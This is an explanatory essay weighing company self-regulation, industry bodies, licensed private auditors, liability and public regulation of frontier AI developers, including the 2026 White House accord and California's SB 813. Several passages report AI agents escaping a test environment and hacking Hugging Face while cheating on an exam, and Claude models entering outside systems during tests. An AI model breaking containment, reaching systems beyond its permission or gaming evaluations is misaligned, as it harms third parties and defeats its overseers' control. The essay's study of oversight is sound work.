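# Private self-regulation versus public regulation of frontier AI companies

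## Who can write, check and enforce the rules

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best-known American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A developer trains a model on very large amounts of text and code, then sells access to it as a chatbot or as a component for other firms' products. Some developers also publish models for anyone to download. Because one model can draft a contract, repair software or help plan laboratory work, its developer cannot know in advance everything people will do with it.

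People disagree about who should govern frontier AI companies, but in the United States the companies largely govern themselves. The federal scheme for reviewing new models is voluntary and involves no licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The safety accord that leaders of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is also voluntary (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

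The harms at issue are larger than those from a faulty product. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper written partly by staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gives examples of worrying capabilities: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, and evading human control. Anthropic's draft federal bill has a shorter list. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could ask a judge to halt a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and only if the foreseeable damage exceeded $1 billion or the deaths and serious injuries exceeded 50.

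Models have already acted outside their limits, on a much smaller scale. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company that was not running the test, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity exam.

### Three jobs, five arrangements

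Regulating a developer involves writing a rule, checking whether the developer complies, and punishing a breach. *The Possibilities and Limits of Self-regulation* divides regulatory authority in much the same way. In a hypothetical case from *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), a new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, and a rule requires its developer to run further tests before release. Somebody has to write that rule and choose the threshold, and somebody has to decide whether the further results are good enough. If the developer releases the model anyway, somebody needs the power to suspend it or impose a fine.

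Different parties can write, check and enforce the rules, so "private" and "public" are rather crude labels for a whole arrangement. Thomas points out that the European Union's AI Act, though a law, leaves technical standards to private bodies whose members are mostly from industry. Five arrangements for frontier AI divide the work roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
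|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-regulation | The developer | The developer, or an auditor it hires | Nobody with legal power; customers, staff and investors may react |
| Supervised industry body | The body, subject to a public agency's approval | The body's examiners | The body, with the agency behind it and appeal to the courts |
| Licensed private regulators | Government sets the outcomes; the private regulator designs the tests | The private regulator | The private regulator withholds approval; government can revoke its license |
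| Liability with insurance | Courts and legislatures set the duty of care; insurers add policy terms | Insurers before harm, courts after it | Courts award damages; insurers raise premiums or refuse cover |
| Public regulation | Legislature and agency | Agency staff, or evaluators who report to them | Agency or court, by fine, ban or loss of license |

Companies that regulate themselves usually set out their rules in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI models in use, says enforcement then depends on reputation, contracts and pressure from peers.

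A supervised industry body also draws on the industry's knowledge, but its rules are binding. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says such a body differs from a trade association because membership is compulsory, the industry funds it, and a public agency can direct or veto what it does.

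One proposal is to have licensed private regulators compete with one another. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, favors a version in which the government decides which outcomes matter and independent verification organizations (IVOs) apply for licenses to test developers against them. To give developers a reason to submit, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbor, under which developers that meet a standard would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for harm) over what users do with a model. Their duties under statute would not change.

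Insurers pay when the companies they insure lose liability suits, so they have a motive to ask for precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that their influence extends only as far as liability does, because a developer has little need for insurance against harms for which no court would make it pay.

### How private incentives and public rules can fail

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) models a company that spends *x* on care. An accident does harm *h* and has probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society minimizes the sum of spending on care and expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company that bears none of the harm has no financial reason to spend anything on care. Real developers bear some of it through lost customers, lawsuits and bad publicity,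 and the important question is how much.

Self-regulation can work very well when those who cause the harm bear all of it. Andrew King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, describes the fishermen of Port Lincoln in Australia, who cut their own catch limits and earned more, because their livelihood depended on the stock they had been depleting. Pressure from customers can have a similar effect. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI companies' self-regulation sometimes works, especially where users can see the improvement, and that seems right for a chatbot that gives wrong answers. But people who were never customers, such as the victims of an epidemic that someone started with a model's help, cannot apply this pressure.

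Information asymmetry, where one side knows much more than the other, further weakens customers' pressure on developers to be careful. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and know it earlier. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that some of this knowledge is tacit and hard to pass on even under a duty to share it. Buyers and investors presumably know even less than regulators, and they cannot pay extra for care if they cannot tell which developers are careful.

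Competition discourages restraint. A developer that tests its model for longer releases it later, and may lose customers and the investors who would have funded its next one. Thomas treats this as a collective action problem in which all the developers might prefer that everyone test for longer, but none wants to go first. An agreement among them could conflict with antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors.

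None of this shows that a government would do better. *Nirvana AI Governance* fairly criticizes advocates of licensing and audits for listing companies' failings but not the government's. The most obvious of these is ignorance. Officials face the same information gap as customers, and public pay scales make it hard to hire people who could close it. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns about $1 million a year.

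Legislation also tends to lag behind the technology, which scholars call the pacing problem. Rules that fitted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4 three years later, and legislatures seldom move that fast.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, or some of them, instead of the public. It does not require bribery. For instance, someone has to decide how large a developer must be before the rules apply, and Thomas warns that established firms will want a threshold that suits them. Private regulators can be captured too. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out that capture is a greater worry for a frontier AI body, which might begin with a handful of firms, than for FINRA, which oversees more than 3,200. Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power but replies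 that outsiders can watch a dozen companies far more closely than several thousand. Both points seem sound, and it is hard to say in advance which would matter more.

Another objection to private rule-making has little to do with incentives. How much risk to accept in exchange for faster progress is a question of values, and Hadfield and Freedman object that a self-governing industry decides it for everyone else. They call this a democratic deficit and contrast it with the government's technical deficit.

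### Shavell's four considerations

Economists of law have a standard way of choosing between lawsuits after harm occurs and safety rules before it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

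If a company understands its risks better than the state does, officials will often demand the wrong precautions, and it is better to hold the company liable for harm and let it choose its own precautions. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favors liability, but they may not know enough. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. The state may know more about weapons. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory federal reviews, argues that private testers lack the security clearances to replace them.

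Companies' limited ability to pay, by contrast, favors safety rules over liability. A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay for the full harm it might cause. The prospect of a lawsuit then deters it too little, because it cannot lose more than it has. *Certified Safe* (2024) applies this point to AI developers, which could cause harms so large that compensation would bankrupt them. A safety rule does not depend on the company's wealth in this way, because it applies before anything has gone wrong.

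Victims are more likely to sue if they can identify who harmed them and prove it. *Certified Safe* argues that they probably could not often prove negligence, because experts understand current models poorly. Shavell's 2008 entry describes a remedy for injurers who sometimes escape liability. If they are held liable with probability *q*, a court can set damages at *h*/*q*, where *h* is the harm. A company held liable one time in four would then pay four times the harm, which makes its incentive right on average. The remedy fails for a catastrophe, because a company that cannot pay for the harm itself cannot pay a multiple of it.

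Liability has a cost advantage over regulation when accidents are rare, because courts have work only when harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that administrative costs are a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Regulating frontier AI may also cost less than regulating most industries, because there are only a few developers to inspect.

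Shavell concluded that societies mostly choose sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI fits neither group neatly, because its possible harms range from a chatbot's bad advice to one user, which looks like an ordinary accident, to a biological weapon, which plainly does not. A formal companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that using both together is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay. Liability and regulation both rest on law, however, so the comparison does not cover a company that answers only to itself.

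### When self-regulation might work

Researchers' accounts of when an industry can govern itself overlap only in part. King's article stresses penalties for members who break the rules, impartial checking, and a forum for revising the rules. *A public role for the private sector*, a study of global business, points to a high risk of government regulation, low competition, activist pressure, and firms whose reputation is a key asset. Stephen Maurer, in The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, names big customers, suppliers with high fixed costs, and thin profit margins. The five conditions below are a provisional list drawn from this literature and from Shavell. An industry might lack one and still govern itself well. Medicine, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power, chemicals and finance differ enough to test the list.

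1. Harm shows soon, and people can trace it to the firm that caused it. A scandal needs a culprit. People who breathe in an odorless carcinogen may not know that anything is wrong, and by the time they fall ill the source may be impossible to establish.

2. Those harmed can punish the firm. They may do it by taking their business elsewhere, by suing or by voting, or somebody may act for them. Maurer credits private initiatives with a 97 percent fall in dolphin deaths worldwide, and on his account the pressure behind private standards comes from big customers. A stranger whom an AI model harms has no subscription to cancel.

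3. Firms share one reputation. After the gas leak of 1984 at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, each further accident threatened the whole chemical industry with losses and tighter regulation, as Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* recounts. That gives firms a reason to police one another. It also tempts each of them to let the others bear the cost.

4. A public backstop exists, meaning a state power to step in that stands behind the private arrangement. Thomas expects that an industry body without one would write a single set of rules and then stop. A backstop may not stay in the background, however. In finance, the Cato Institute complains, the SEC went from "holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room."

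5. Outsiders can check compliance. The chemical industry's program after Bhopal, Responsible Care, at first had no effective outside inspection and no means of penalizing members, and King's study of 1999 found that participants were cutting toxic emissions more slowly than other firms. *Beyond Training* rated self-regulation the weakest of four ways of governing AI models in use, partly because three of the measures it examined need a trusted third party to vouch for the results. That follows in some degree from its definitions, which exclude an independent certifier from the start. Still, the other conditions lean heavily on this one: victims cannot punish a breach that nobody has detected, and an agency has no occasion to step in.

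## The case for leaving safety to the companies

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson want AI developers to handle safety themselves, without a new federal statute. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most developers use to train their models, share much of this outlook. Both executives play down fears of runaway AI and stress each company's responsibility for its own products, according to Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). This position still leaves room for concern about the technology. Johnson called AI serious and told developers that they did not need the government's permission to be careful: "If they want to slow it down, they should," NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* quotes him as saying.

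### The arguments

The people who built a model know it best. After meeting AI executives at the White House on September 29, 2026, Trump said, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* makes the point more carefully, saying that developers hold technical knowledge that regulators may lack. This knowledge is a better reason to let developers choose their own tests than to let them decide how much danger other people should accept. Taken literally, Trump's remark is also an argument against outside auditors, though he endorsed them the same afternoon.

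A company can also rewrite an internal rule in a few weeks, while legislation can fall behind the technology. A House task force published its principles for AI in 2024, and by September 2026 Johnson was telling reporters that progress in the technology had "rendered obsolete" what it proposed. OpenAI's conduct that week also supports the case for self-regulation. The day before the White House meeting, it cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because internal tests showed that the model fell short of its safety standards, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). However, a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it tightened it, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it did so to correct a mistake or to meet a launch date.

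Companies also have a reputation to protect. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," Trump said, as quoted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). In Shavell's model of accidents, a company that expects an accident to cost it *L* in lost customers and market value will spend on care as if the harm were *L*. If *L* equals the true harm *h*, the company takes the right amount of care without a regulator. *L* may well exceed *h* for an embarrassing chatbot failure, but *h* would be far larger than *L* for an epidemic, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. The argument is therefore stronger for everyday products than for the catastrophes that prompted the debate.

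There is little evidence from cases between those extremes. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 brought OpenAI a lawsuit and bad publicity but did not ruin the company, and it may have made OpenAI more careful. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. He also said it wanted safety claims strong enough to spare people "a bunch of anxiety".

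Trump also argues that the law already covers AI companies. "We automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that," he said. Prosecutors can charge people who use a model to commit crimes, and consumer law forbids companies to mislead their customers. The suit over Hugging Face relies on a computer-fraud statute, and the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even though its agents acted on their own. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and federal agencies as increasingly aggressive in investigating alleged harms. But nobody yet knows how well existing laws apply to AI. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws applied to harms from chatbots. Most of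 these laws are also enforced only after somebody has been hurt.

Competition with China is the most influential argument in Washington. Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium on AI development, with serious consequences for national security. Trump describes a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place". His administration also objects to much milder rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) criticizes onerous regulation and the costs of differing state laws. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, doubts that companies could survive under 50 state frameworks.

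These objections apply to different kinds of regulation. A single federal statute could replace the patchwork of state laws, so the patchwork is not an argument against such a statute. A moratorium would stop development, whereas a rule requiring, say, two weeks of outside testing would only delay each release. That delay matters less the further ahead the United States is, and Trump says it is "leading by a lot". Defenders of self-regulation could fairly answer that small rules accumulate, and that nobody can be sure how long a lead will last.

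Huang sees "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" because developers invent safety technology as well as new capabilities. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed, similarly counts safety work as part of the innovation that policy should leave room for. Some safety research surely makes products better, but OpenAI gave up a release for safety reasons, which looks like a trade-off. And if safety did not conflict with innovation, a law requiring it would not hinder developers much.

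The last argument is that rules protect established developers, which, unlike start-ups, can spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars in sales. According to *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese article that draws on reporting by Politico, Vice President JD Vance warned that calls for regulation could be a "Trojan horse" pushed by companies that stood to gain. Zuckerberg opposed an industry regulator modeled on FINRA in a call with Trump in August 2026, and he thinks each developer should set its own pace. Meta is an incumbent, so its opposition suggests that it does not expect such rules to help it, or expects them to help its rivals more. Incumbents can also shut out newcomers through standards they write privately, which is partly why antitrust law exists.

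### How a safety framework works

Self-regulation relies on documents as well as good intentions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began publishing safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024. These frameworks use different terms but follow much the same sequence. Crowell & Moring also mention a wave of state laws that require transparency plans.

A developer first sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before ordinary precautions became inadequate. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer sets the threshold before it knows how a new model will perform, which reduces the temptation to change it in the week of a launch.

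The developer then tests the model, usually starting with tests that take little effort, such as sets of questions about laboratory procedure. If the model does well, the developer may ask specialists to probe it, or run a trial that compares people using the model with people who have only a search engine. Testers often use a version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide what the model can do. Even so, a low score may mean only that the testers failed to draw out the model's abilities.

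A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Some limit what users can get out of it, such as filters that block questions about growing a pathogen. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters.

Finally, someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the framework OpenAI published in 2025, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether to release the model, restrict it to certain customers, delay it or, as with Astra 6.1, cancel it.

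In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The company had not established that the model reached the weapons threshold, but its tests could not rule this out. Another developer with the same results might have released its model with ordinary safeguards, and nobody outside the company would have had the authority to object.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. One developer's caution can therefore depend on that of its rivals, and a company acting alone can do little about that.

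Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on setting thresholds and running tests, supports outside safety research, and gives members a way to warn one another about vulnerabilities and threats. For example, a developer that discovers a new way to defeat filters can tell its competitors before criminals find it. However, the Forum does not inspect or fine its members, so it is much more like a trade association than like FINRA.

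### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge that uses Trump's preferred name for AI, has somewhat different members from the Forum. It began at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and circulated a draft, and that Huang gathered support for it. Six executives signed it with Trump on September 29, 2026: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Zuckerberg and Huang.

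Others attended the lunch but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not join the accord. The accord refers to every company that trains and deploys frontier models, and as Crowell & Moring observe, far more companies deploy models than train them.

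The accord has four clauses and originally had no timetable. On December 3 the signatories met the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials Trump had appointed in October, and agreed on dates. Stan (2026) published the dates on December 6 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Clause | What each company should do | Dates agreed on December 3, 2026 |
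|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent party assess the controls | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
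| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The clause on internal controls covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also calls for companies to monitor a model's alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches its developer's intentions, and to make sure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". That wording followed several embarrassing disclosures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organizations' systems during tests, as well as incidents at Meta and OpenAI. The accord calls for "robust" controls without defining the word. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, complains that it also leaves "alignment"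 undefined and offers no way to measure robustness or alignment.

The internal team will probably change least, since many developers already have one. Its job is to make sure that controls work and that someone fixes the faults. The clause does not specify whether the team could delay a release while that happens, the power that would matter most a few days before a launch.

The external auditor is the most important addition, but the accord gives little detail about it. Companies are to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", so in practice each chooses its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do, so a weak filter could pass if it worked as designed. The December dates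 set when a company must hire an auditor but, as Stan points out, not when the auditor must finish.

Under the fourth clause, the auditors' reports go to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that the problems are fixed. The company does not have to publish anything. Directors might well act on a bad report, because they answer for the company's value, but customers and victims might not learn of it. The commitment on timing is also the weakest of the set. According to CNA (2026), companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January.

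Under the four clauses, each company checks itself and hires someone else to check it again. The clauses do not provide for companies to police each other, as Trump described, or to grade "each other's homework", as Musk said the executives had agreed to do. The companies' only joint commitment is to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. Even this carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued developers under antitrust law for allegedly coordinating the pace of AI development.

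### Breaches, and the reply that this is a start

Trump's voluntary AI safety accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment for national security threats compares the accord with the agreements his old team negotiated. The law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. He writes that a government lawyer would strike out the accord's statement that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, because nobody could show that a company had broken it.

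Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He is right about the text as it stands, but a little harsh, since the accord also declares that the companies "are committed to doing this". A public promise may also carry some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, and it might easily make a case against a developer that claimed an audit it had never commissioned. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls.

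Defenders of the accord mostly concede that it is incomplete. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", which is a reasonable defense of a text that six rivals had to accept. The accord publicly commits the companies to outside audits, and they agreed to dates within ten weeks. It also says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that Congress would eventually need to legislate, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

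The prospect of a law could give companies a reason to keep their word, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely they think a law is. On the morning of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not support "guardrails" or other limits on AI development, which must have weakened the threat of a law. There is also a precedent for delay, since Congress was still considering a bill three years after President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in 2023.

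A company may sign and still think voluntary rules are not enough. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for regulation of every American frontier developer, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him. At the White House, Amodei said that the technology had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion".

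## The case for markets: competing private regulators, liability and insurance

Under the White House accord, each developer picks its own auditor and decides what the auditor should look for. Advocates of markets would keep private auditors but make them accountable to someone other than the developer. Some want the government to license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who do poor work. Others want courts to make developers pay for harm, and expect insurers, who would share the cost, to insist on precautions. Both groups hope that profit will draw skilled engineers into safety work, since government salaries are too low to attract them.

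### Regulatory markets

The licensing proposal comes from Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the proposal would cover. They published an early version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), soon after OpenAI released GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) start from the problem that AI rules are vague. Under Canada's standard for soft toys, by contrast, a toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimeters in seven seconds or less. AI developers have no comparable test for whether a model is "robust" or "fair". The main international standard for managing AI requires a company to set objectives and assess its impacts, but lets the company decide what to measure.

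China has gone further than most countries in writing numerical rules for AI. One of its standards requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. States can evidently write such rules, but it is unclear whether the rules are good. A developer could train a model to pass this kind of test, and nobody yet knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of Chinese systems.

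Hadfield and Clark propose that the government decide what outcome it wants and license several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. Every developer must buy oversight from one of them. The private regulator works out the detailed requirements, inspects its clients and can fine them. Developers compare regulators on cost and efficiency, and may switch. In principle they cannot switch to a regulator that accepts lower safety, because every regulator must show that it achieves the government's outcome to keep its license.

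Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government first announces a date by which each frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find out what harmful help it will give. Experts then examine the companies that apply for licenses. The standard is deliberately general at first, requiring a company's testing to justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks on the model would not make terrorists better at producing dangerous toxins. The experts decide what counts as "high confidence", re-examine the licensed companies often, and replace their judgment with measurable requirements as they learn. One company might employ biologists to question the model, and another might build an AI system that tries thousands of phrasings. The government need not prefer either method if both find whatever harmful help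 the model will give.

Competition among private regulators is an attractive way to get new testing methods built, but the government would find it very hard to measure how well each regulator prevents catastrophes. Self-driving cars crash often enough for a government to compare the accident rates of two regulators' clients, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a lax regulator's clients together have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent, so the lax regulator would most likely have the same clean record as a strict one. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was meant to let it do without.

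Frontier AI also has few companies for regulators to compete over. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government might oversee five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies. This is a good argument for private regulation of AI used in banking or hiring, but at the frontier there might be as many regulators as developers. A regulator with two clients depends heavily on keeping both, and Hadfield and Clark accept that competition may fail where only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI. They propose enlarging the market by having regulators seek licenses in many countries. A developer could then enter several countries under one regulator's supervision, while each government kept its own goals.

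Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge failures among the precedents. Credit rating agencies, which judged the safety of investments before the 2008 financial crisis, had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration had far too little money for oversight, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported. Hadfield and Clark conclude that regulatory markets work only if the government is willing to regulate the private regulators. That seems right, and it means that regulatory markets can't make up for weak government.

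### Ball's opt-in version

Dean Ball took up the idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written while he was a fellow at Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification. The main change is that developers could choose whether to take part. His scheme has seven steps:

1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license private standard-setting bodies, which must show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
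2. A developer may ask one of these bodies for a certificate that it meets the body's published standards for safety and security. The body audits it once a year.
3. A certified developer receives a safe harbor from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The commission periodically audits each private body and decides whether to license it again.
5. The safe harbor does not cover a developer that has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
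6. The private body can take the safe harbor away from a developer that breaks its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the license of a private body that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring a client's breaches.

Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to decide how safe AI must be. Ball would leave that decision mostly to the private bodies, at least until lawmakers have enough experience to set targets. He also would not give the commission broad power to make rules. His version is easier to start because it doesn't require agreement on outcomes first, but it does less to address the democratic deficit that troubles Hadfield.

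The safe harbor is meant to attract developers, but Ball also defends it on principle. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and suing a power company because a customer misused electricity would make little sense. Ball thinks AI will become a similar foundation for everything else. He imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the drinkers ever do.

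Unlike the water seller, an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help with a particular plan and can filter users' requests. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) uses the example of nuclear power to reach the opposite conclusion to the thought experiment's. Operators of nuclear plants remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate, and the paper argues that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse of their systems.

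Ball's practical complaints about lawsuits are harder to dismiss. He reports that victims receive about 85 percent of the money in the federal vaccine-injury compensation program, against roughly half in tort cases. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money, so if a start-up built a careless product on a large developer's model, they would be tempted to sue the developer, whatever its share of the blame. Judges and jurors with no special knowledge of AI would write the first standards, in whatever order cases arrived.

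The protection covers misuse by others but not a developer's own accidents, so it would presumably not have helped OpenAI in the suit over Hugging Face, where the company's own agents did the damage during a test. Legislators could also limit it to smaller harms, for instance property damage below $500 million. Above that level, they could give developers no protection, or only a presumption that they took reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to overturn.

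Without such a ceiling, a certified developer would owe nothing in tort if a customer used its model to start an epidemic, unless the developer had been grossly careless. Certification would then have to provide all the incentive for care that the threat of a lawsuit provides now.

### Would it stop a race to leniency?

Developers who can choose their regulator may choose the most lenient one, but Ball argues that the risk of losing their safe harbor should deter them. In Ball's example, companies A and B both choose Regulator C because it is known to be the most lenient. B's poorly supervised models then cause a major harm, and the commission revokes C's license. A loses its safe harbor along with B, although A did nothing wrong.

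Suppose that company A saves *s* a year by choosing regulator C over a stricter one, that losing the safe harbor would cost A *H*, and that C has a probability *p* of losing its license in a given year. On money alone, A should stay with C as long as *s* is greater than *p* × *H*. If leniency saves A $50 million a year, the safe harbor is worth $1 billion and the chance of revocation is 2 percent, A's expected loss is $20 million a year, so it should stay. A would do better by leaving only if the chance of revocation exceeded 5 percent a year.

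For frequent and visible harms, such as frauds committed with a poorly guarded model, the chance could easily be that high, and Ball's penalty might work well. A would even have a reason to monitor B. But a lax regulator may go decades without a catastrophe, and *p* is almost by definition small for that kind of harm. The penalty also shrinks if A can move to another regulator within a month, because A then loses only a month of protection.

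The commission might also hesitate to revoke. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct. If C certified four of the six largest developers, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission would be under great pressure to find a milder remedy. A cap on each regulator's market share, which Hadfield and Clark suggest for other reasons, would reduce this pressure.

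The periodic audits in Ball's fourth step could catch a lax regulator before anyone is hurt, which makes them more important than the threat to Company A. The audits depend on officials who can tell a rigorous test from a superficial one.

### What the states have enacted

California passed two laws on private AI auditors in September 2026. Earlier descriptions of one of them, SB 813, can be misleading because the bill changed so much in the legislature. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it began as a proposal about how long occupational therapists should keep their clients' records. Legislators replaced that text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. In one draft, certification was an affirmative defense, which can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's account of the facts is true. A later draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would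 assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, as chapter 179 of that year's statutes, without either protection. It contains no safe harbor, and in a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit of the model to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law also states that it does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organization or undergo an audit.

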